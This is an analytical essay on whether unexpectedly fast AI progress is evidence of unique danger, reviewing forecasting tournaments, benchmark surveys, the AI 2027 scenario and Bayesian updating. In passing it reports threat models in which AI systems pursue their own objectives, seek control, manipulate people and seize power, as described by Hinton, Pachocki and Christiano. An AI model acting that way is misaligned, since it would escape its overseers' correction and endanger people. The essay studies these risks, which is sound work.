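# Is surprisingly fast AI progress strong evidence that AI is uniquely dangerous?

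## What is the argument from surprising progress to danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. Most of today's leading systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that developers train on data because nobody knows how to write the necessary rules by hand. The best known are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, brought them to the general public. The systems have improved quickly since then, and some researchers, including some at the companies that build them, warn that AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Other researchers find this far-fetched.

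Surprise plays a large part in the dispute. Some people began to worry when AI did something they had not expected for decades, and they take the surprise itself as a sign of danger. In its simplest form their argument runs:

1. AI systems now do things that people thought were reserved for humans.
2. Most researchers did not expect this so soon.
3. So AI is dangerous in a way that other technologies are not.

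### The steps left out

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. A malaria vaccine that arrived thirty years ahead of schedule would astonish medical researchers, and nobody would count it as a threat. Anyone who finds the argument persuasive is filling in further steps, probably something like these:

- AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace, or at least does not stop soon.
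- It reaches dangerous capabilities, that is, abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon.
- People misuse those abilities, or AI systems escape their developers' control and do harm that nobody ordered.
- The defences fail: laws, security measures, monitoring and the option of switching a system off do not stop the harm before it becomes a catastrophe.

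Any of these could be false while both premises are true. For example, progress might not continue. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, went far beyond his earlier machines, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The first general-purpose electronic computer came about a century later. Fast early progress is some reason to expect more, but people have been wrong about this before.

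The step about control brings in an AI system's disposition, which neither premise mentions. Premise 1 is about capability, meaning what a system can do when somebody uses or instructs it. Whether the system would escape control also depends on its disposition, meaning what it tends to do with its capabilities, including when nobody asked. A locksmith can open most of the doors in a town, but the neighbours don't worry because they trust the locksmith not to break in. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an objection of this kind in 2023. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that he completely disagreed that machines would dominate humans simply because they were smarter. His objection does not apply to misuse, because a person who uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers supplies the bad intention, and the system only has to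 be capable of the attack.

The conclusion is also that AI is dangerous "in a way that other technologies are not". Nuclear weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale too, so this means that AI poses a risk of catastrophe because of features that other powerful technologies lack. For example, an AI system might pursue aims of its own, which no bomb does. Anyone defending the conclusion has to name such a feature and compare AI with other technologies, and a list of AI's unexpected successes doesn't provide that comparison.

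An outcome is a surprise when a named group of forecasters had given it a low probability, or when it came well before their median date (the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening). The same event can surprise one forecaster and not another, so "AI progress was surprising" is incomplete without saying who was surprised. A surprise is primarily evidence that the forecasters misunderstood something about the field, and their mistake may or may not bear on whether AI is dangerous.

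### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People who argue about AI and catastrophe often defend conclusions of very different strength, from the modest claim that advanced AI could be dangerous to the strong claim that catastrophe is likely.

The online essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* defends the modest conclusion in its title. Its first premise is that AI will probably change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything else in the history of our species. Its second is that people find such change hard to steer, particularly when powerful nations, companies and AI systems want different things. It concludes that the change could turn out very badly for humanity, without estimating how probable that is. This restraint is sensible, but the first premise is a very large forecast that a sceptic could reject. The argument also rests on the speed of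 change rather than on surprise, since a change that everyone expected could still be too fast to steer.

Simple arithmetic shows how much more the strong conclusion requires. Suppose that the four missing steps are the only path to catastrophe, and that each has the same probability given that the earlier ones have happened. For catastrophe to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of more than about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about one half. If each step had a probability of 50%, the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because misuse and loss of control are separate routes whose risks partly add up, and the steps are unlikely to be equally probable. Still, moderate uncertainty about every step is enough to make the risk worth taking seriously, while the strong conclusion requires good evidence for each step.

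Participants argued over the two conclusions in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a discussion that began with a chapter by the novelist George Eliot. Eliot's narrator imagines machines that come to feed, repair and reproduce themselves until they supersede humanity. One participant argued that if someone could have this worry in 1879, it cannot depend in any deep way on the technical details of modern AI. Others replied that an old idea may be a good one, and that technical evidence helps adjust its probability. The first participant granted that general reasoning could show catastrophe to be possible, but said that many people now call it probable, which takes much more to show. One of his critics largely agreed, and thought a Victorian could reasonably have put the probability above 5%, but not above 50%.

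Another participant then said that the quick approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, was "the main reason most people are worried". He split the probability of catastrophe into the chance that AGI comes soon and the chance of catastrophe if it does, and said that recent results had mainly raised the first. The reply was that expecting AGI soon does not by itself justify a high probability of catastrophe, since anyone could reasonably have believed all along that AGI would come eventually.

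Both sides are partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is certain to arrive eventually and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it does. If a run of surprises raises the chance that it arrives within ten years from 10% to 60%, the risk from arrivals in that decade rises from 1% to 6%. That is a good reason to worry sooner, but the total risk is still 10%. The total rises only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, perhaps because there is less time to prepare or because the quick method is also the riskier one. Surprising progress alone does not establish that early arrival is more dangerous.

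### Three people who made the argument

Geoffrey Hinton is probably the best-known researcher who became alarmed about AI because its progress surprised him. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Google in May 2023. He had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained a joke. He was also struck by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It had far fewer connections than a human brain and yet, he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) covered, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. AI Business quotes him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" about whether machines would overtake human intelligence,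 and he went on to ask how people would survive it. He explicitly extended the trend, saying that if you take the recent improvement "and propagate it forwards", the result is scary.

Hinton also had a reason beyond the bare argument. In a later interview, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he traced his fear to his work on computers that might run language models on 30 watts of power, which convinced him that digital computation has an advantage over the brain. He gave this reason from the start, explaining the advantage at a conference in the same week that his departure became public. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his point that many copies of one model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics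 can pass it on only by long and painful teaching.

At the same conference he supplied most of the missing steps. He said that somebody would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that the systems would find that more control helps with almost any goal. They would be able to manipulate people, having read everything Machiavelli wrote. Bad actors would want robot soldiers, and competition between companies and between countries would make it unrealistic to stop AI development. None of these claims depends on progress having been surprising, and people could accept or reject them whether or not they had foreseen GPT-4. In 2023 they were also mostly predictions about systems that did not yet exist, so they needed evidence of their own.

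A forecaster's numbers are better evidence than his sense of surprise, and Hinton's range did not move earlier when AI progress surprised him. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that in 2023 he moved to a tentative range of 5 to 20 years. In April 2025 he said that AI had "developed even faster than I thought" and gave a range of 4 to 19 years, which PPC Land reported as a significant acceleration. But he gave the new range about two years after the old one, so it begins and ends about a year later. He also said there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, so perhaps his expectations had shifted inside the range.

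On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a warning about AI in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* summarised it as saying that AI was evolving so fast that humans found it ever harder to understand and control. That summary resembles the argument from surprise, but Pachocki (2026) does not claim that the pace surprised him. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results persuaded him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than humans in his lifetime, and he regards the present as in line with what the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in the last century. He does say that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that the results become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

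He also addresses each missing step. On continued progress, he has a "strong expectation" that the present speed could carry on into recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. He bases this on internal results, which outsiders cannot check. On harm, he argues that an AI system could be very dangerous with enough human abilities, even if it lacked some, and he singles out breaking into computer systems. On control, he expects some systems to pursue their own objectives, a case of misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. His employer had begun releasing its newest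 model only days before (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

Pachocki largely expected the progress and is worried. Others acknowledge surprising progress without sharing that worry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, conceded in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that generative AI "works better than most people expected". But he disputed Hinton's statement that it worked well, arguing that the systems made random mistakes and nobody could trust them.

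The shortest version of the argument comes from an anonymous reader's comment on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a collection of the main arguments written for the research group AI Impacts. None of the ten relies on progress being surprising. When someone asked in the comments what reasons for concern the list had missed, one answer was that recent progress "wasn't predicted very well in advance, indicating uncharted waters". This supports the modest conclusion that we should proceed carefully and watch for danger, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, because progress we failed to predict could turn out to be safe or dangerous.

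### The complaint about experts

Readers in the same discussion also criticized the tenth argument on the list, expert opinion, which is that typical AI researchers and forecasters give a chance of human extinction or something similar that is too large to ignore. One reader was surprised that it ranked as the least compelling of the ten, but others were not. One of them replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI and had a terrible record on timing. Another granted that expert opinion was useful to people who knew little about the subject, but said that for everyone else it became an appeal to authority. That objection applies more strongly to the popular version, in which "everyone knows" that AI is dangerous, because "everyone" includes many people who have never looked into the matter.

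This complaint is hard to reconcile with the argument from surprise. Premise 2 is that most researchers misjudged how fast AI would advance. Anyone who relies on that premise has admitted that the researchers' forecasts were poor, so they can hardly cite the same researchers' forecasts of catastrophe without defending them. Researchers who were wrong about speed may still be right about danger, but anyone who holds both positions needs to explain why.

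Judging the argument requires knowing which advances surprised which forecasters, which arrived on time or late, and how much such surprises should change a reasonable person's estimate of danger. It also requires knowing whether a machine that succeeds at a task once reserved for humans has the general ability that a human brings to it. Some of the argument's missing steps can be observed directly: whether the unexpected gains include abilities that can do great harm, whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes, and whether AI is speeding up its own development. Agreement among experts may or may not count as evidence. Finally, to conclude that AI is uniquely dangerous, one must identify what it has that other dangerous technologies lack.

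## Which AI advances surprised researchers, and which did not?

The argument's second premise is that most researchers did not expect today's AI systems so soon. Checking this requires numerical forecasts recorded in advance, because people who are surprised afterwards may misremember what they expected. Such forecasts are scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, concludes that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The few good records that exist provide mixed evidence for the premise.

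### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Others were domain experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

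Three of those questions asked for the best AI score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

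| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. One event with a 25% probability is not very surprising, but all four outcomes missed in the same direction. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been roughly 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because a single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could produce all four misses, so it is probably fairer to count them as one large error than as four separate surprises.

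Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in other technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among domain experts.

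These errors also cast some doubt on the experts' more accurate forecasts about AI. In both fields, the specialists expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did, and this optimism proved more accurate for AI but not for hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood language models better, or they may just have been enthusiasts whose technology happened to advance quickly. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a participant's beliefs about catastrophe.

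### Other forecasts that were too low

Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged prize contests in which skilled forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the next four years. Their central forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but the best model reached about 50%. Their forecast for MMLU was also too low, by about ten percentage points. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand inputs designed to fool them, which measures reliability more than skill. Participants in the 2022 tournament could have seen the jump on MATH before they submitted their final forecasts, and they still underestimated progress on it.

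A more recent example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of these problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, but before the 2026 forecast came due, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

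The experts underestimated progress, but the hard set was too small to measure by how much. A reader pointed out in the comments that it had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. The same reader noted that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The experts also disagreed with one another and with the superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030.

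Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat this kind of error as a danger in itself, arguing that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and leave safety measures behind. Benchmark scores do seem to have often risen faster than experts expected. But most of the forecasters who made these errors had expected moderate progress, and other people had expected a great deal.

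### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents found the survey through social media or a newsletter, so they don't represent AI researchers as a whole. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

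Their median forecasts for five benchmarks came out as follows:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
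| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The earlier scores leave out OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified at around the time the survey began. Forecasters who knew about o3 had an easier task than the table suggests. Even so, the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than expected. The OSWorld forecast was too low by nearly 13 points. Epoch AI called it fairly close, but its analysis originally used a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

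The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that happened too. Many had doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their mistake was that they did not expect models to give beginners meaningful help (known as uplift) towards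 such a weapon, which is enough on its own for the high level.

So two of the survey's clearest misses, on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, lay in areas tied to harm. I wouldn't—

on the strength of two questions—read a general rule into this. A 30% event is only a mild surprise, and the same people correctly expected the cybersecurity level to rise. The risk level is also OpenAI's own decision. A reader of a later AI Futures Project post objected that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their biological risk levels partly as a precaution, when they expected the ability soon or could not rule it out.

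The respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the gap. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

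These forecasters did better on benchmarks than the tournament's participants, but their task was easier because they were predicting about one year ahead instead of two or three and had already seen ChatGPT and its successors. Within the group, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant.

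### Advances that came late

People have also predicted AI advances that did not arrive on time. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in service at the end of 2020. Hinton, who was later surprised by the progress of language models, overestimated how quickly AI would advance in medicine. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still rely on radiologists ten years later.

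A more detailed test is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The scenario was therefore close to a real forecast, although its authors knew that a story this specific was unlikely to be right in every detail.

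In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI systems would be like held up well.

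The 65% figure is an average over categories. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those fifteen predictions concerned computing power. One of the worst results was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's replies to readers, an author explained that they had started from too high an estimate, so the grade was arguably too harsh. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would still have been very fast by most people's standards. It would have delayed the scenario's leap to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

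Another ambitious forecast was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI shrank from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. But in July 2026, the site's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, more than six years away. The date had moved later by about as much time as had passed, so users had seen progress but did not think AGI was any closer.

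### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecasts several times in 2026. They had moved their date for fully autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian report on a *Guardian* article. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would prefer to its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

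The biggest change came in November, when METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and called it "very unexpected". They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

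Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the author changed this view after seeing how well AI systems handled very large programming jobs.

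Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising. He pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Yet in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the estimate of the people who were surprised.

It is too early to call the November revisions a forecasting failure, because METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems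 could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and METR studied only Anthropic, so both findings may be correct.

Some advances can't be scored as surprising or expected because nobody seems to have recorded a forecast. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. It also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reacted to the recent run of AI proofs by repeating the same expletive four times. The proof is a remarkable achievement if it is sound, but Aaronson's astonishment doesn't tell us how likely he had thought such advances were, or what other mathematicians expected.

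### Would simple extrapolation have done better?

The second premise holds for some groups and not for others. In 2022, superforecasters gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to what AI systems later achieved, and domain experts gave about 25%. People who already expected rapid progress were close on most benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted more progress that year than occurred. The evidence is less direct for AI researchers as a whole. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI experts, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. This 13-year change suggests that something in that year surprised them. But the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the dates were never very firm.

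If experts missed a trend that simple extrapolation would have predicted, their surprise is better evidence about their forecasting than about AI. The tournament offers some support for this. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

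However, that result covers all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, not just AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI, since it would have predicted no improvement on MATH.

More specific evidence indicates that the forecasters underestimated the trends behind AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of AI development. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91.4%. Over five years, spending would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 at the superforecasters' rates and about 4 to 26 at Epoch AI's. People who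 expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally have expected weaker systems.

But extrapolation would not have made every forecast accurate. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey extrapolated revenue by assuming it would double or triple each year. Tripling even the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, while the companies reached $30.4 billion. And if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, extending the old trend would have missed that speedup.

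A forecaster also has to decide which curve to extend. A follow-up to *AI 2027* compared METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete with two versions of the report's projection. Progress was roughly on schedule against a central projection from the model, at 1.04 times the projected pace, but a third slower than the originally published projection, at 0.66 times, which contained an error. Someone who had extended the benchmark trends in 2022 would probably have been less surprised than the superforecasters were, but they would still have had to guess how well benchmark scores reflect the ability to do useful work.

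## How much should a surprise raise the estimate of danger?

A surprise should raise an estimate of danger only if it was more likely to happen in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this idea into a calculation. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

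The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then AI advances faster than she expected. If she thinks these advances were 1.5 times as likely in a world where AI causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't, her odds become 1.5 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 14%. If she thinks they were five times as likely, her odds become 5 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 36%.

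How strongly advances point to danger depends on how much more likely they were in a dangerous world than in a safe one, not on how surprising they were. Advances with a 3% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 2% chance in a safe one would be very surprising, but their likelihood ratio would be 1.5, the same as for unsurprising advances with chances of 60% and 40%. A particular set of winning lottery numbers is far less probable than any AI advance, but it is no evidence of danger because it is equally probable in both worlds.

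Several surprises can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Four independent surprises, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 5, which raises an estimate of 10% to 36%. But the 2022 tournament's four misses on AI were probably not independent, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

### Why news about speed is weak evidence of danger

News about the speed of AI progress should change the estimate of danger only to the extent that the risk of catastrophe depends on speed. Suppose that the risk is 20% if progress is fast and 8% if it is slow, and that someone gives fast progress a 40% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 8%, or 12.8%. If a surprise then convinces her that fast progress has a 70% chance, her estimate rises to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 8%, or 16.4%.

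She has changed her mind a lot about speed and only a little about danger. Going from 40% to 70% on fast progress takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, but the same evidence has a ratio of only about 1.3 for catastrophe. Even if news about speed made her certain that progress will be fast, it would raise her estimate of catastrophe only to 20%. If her estimate reaches 50% after she watches a new AI system at work, she has either learned something besides how fast AI is progressing or changed her mind about how dangerous fast progress is.

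These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the gap between 20% and 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 60% under fast progress and 2% under slow progress would raise their overall estimate from about 25% to about 43% on the same news. Someone who thinks speed makes no difference wouldn't change their estimate. So people who agree about the surprise may still disagree about what it shows, because they disagree about why speed would matter.

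A surprise might affect the estimate of danger because it leaves people less time to prepare, shows that our models of AI are poor, or supports a theory that predicted both the progress and the danger.

### Less time to prepare

Paul Christiano grew more alarmed because AI progressed so quickly. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave a series of public lectures on the risk that AI systems will seize control. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

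In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious error was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Christiano now gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if development does not slow down. Multiplying that by the 50% chance from the coin flip gives a risk of about 17%. Christiano may not have intended this calculation, but the result fits his statement that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

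Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016. So the surprise changed Christiano's dates much more than his account of how a takeover would happen. His reasons for thinking that early dates are dangerous are separate from the surprise. He thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop thieves from copying a very powerful system, so a company that delayed a release for safety might lose the system to somebody less careful. He also doubts that current methods of assessing risk would detect trouble early enough. People could work on both problems if they had more time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz likewise says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

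Fast progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a good reason to think it is more dangerous than slow progress. The size of the effect depends on what people would do with the extra time. Security tends to improve when companies spend money on it. But governments and companies could easily waste ten years of slow progress, and an alarming surprise may get them to act. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano described AI's results in mathematics that October, which he thought surpassed those of the previous decade, as "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. Noticing fast progress early recovers some of the lost time, provided that people respond.

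### Poor models of AI

When forecasters miss badly, they should trust their understanding of AI less, which can raise or lower their estimate of danger. Suppose two people put 70% of their weight on their own model of AI and 30% on a crude outside guess that the risk is 25%. Someone whose model gave a risk of 2% moves up to about 9%, while someone whose model gave 90% moves down to about 70%. The 25% is arbitrary, but any guess between 2% and 90% would raise the low estimate and lower the high one.

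The source of a forecasting error also matters. Part of the tournament forecasters' error was about spending on AI training, and a mistake about company budgets is no reason to doubt someone's beliefs about whether AI systems will obey their developers. Anyone who uses the surprise as evidence about control needs to explain why the same misunderstanding would affect beliefs about both spending and control.

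Poor prediction can be a danger in itself, because developers who can't tell in advance what a new AI system will be able to do can't be sure of having the right safeguards ready when they switch it on. An engineer can make a bridge safe because she can calculate the loads on it before it opens. Developers can reduce the danger by testing systems thoroughly before release and by keeping wide safety margins, as engineers do with materials they don't fully understand.

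### A theory that predicted both

A surprise would be much stronger evidence if one theory had predicted both fast progress and catastrophe, and its rivals had predicted neither. The obvious test case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to argue that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. He debated the subject with Christiano, who expected smoother progress and gave humanity better odds. In late 2021 they looked for a question they could check, and settled on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

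In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal, about the same as the tournament's domain experts, and a 4% chance that one would solve the contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher. After the gold-level results of July 2025, a reader reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

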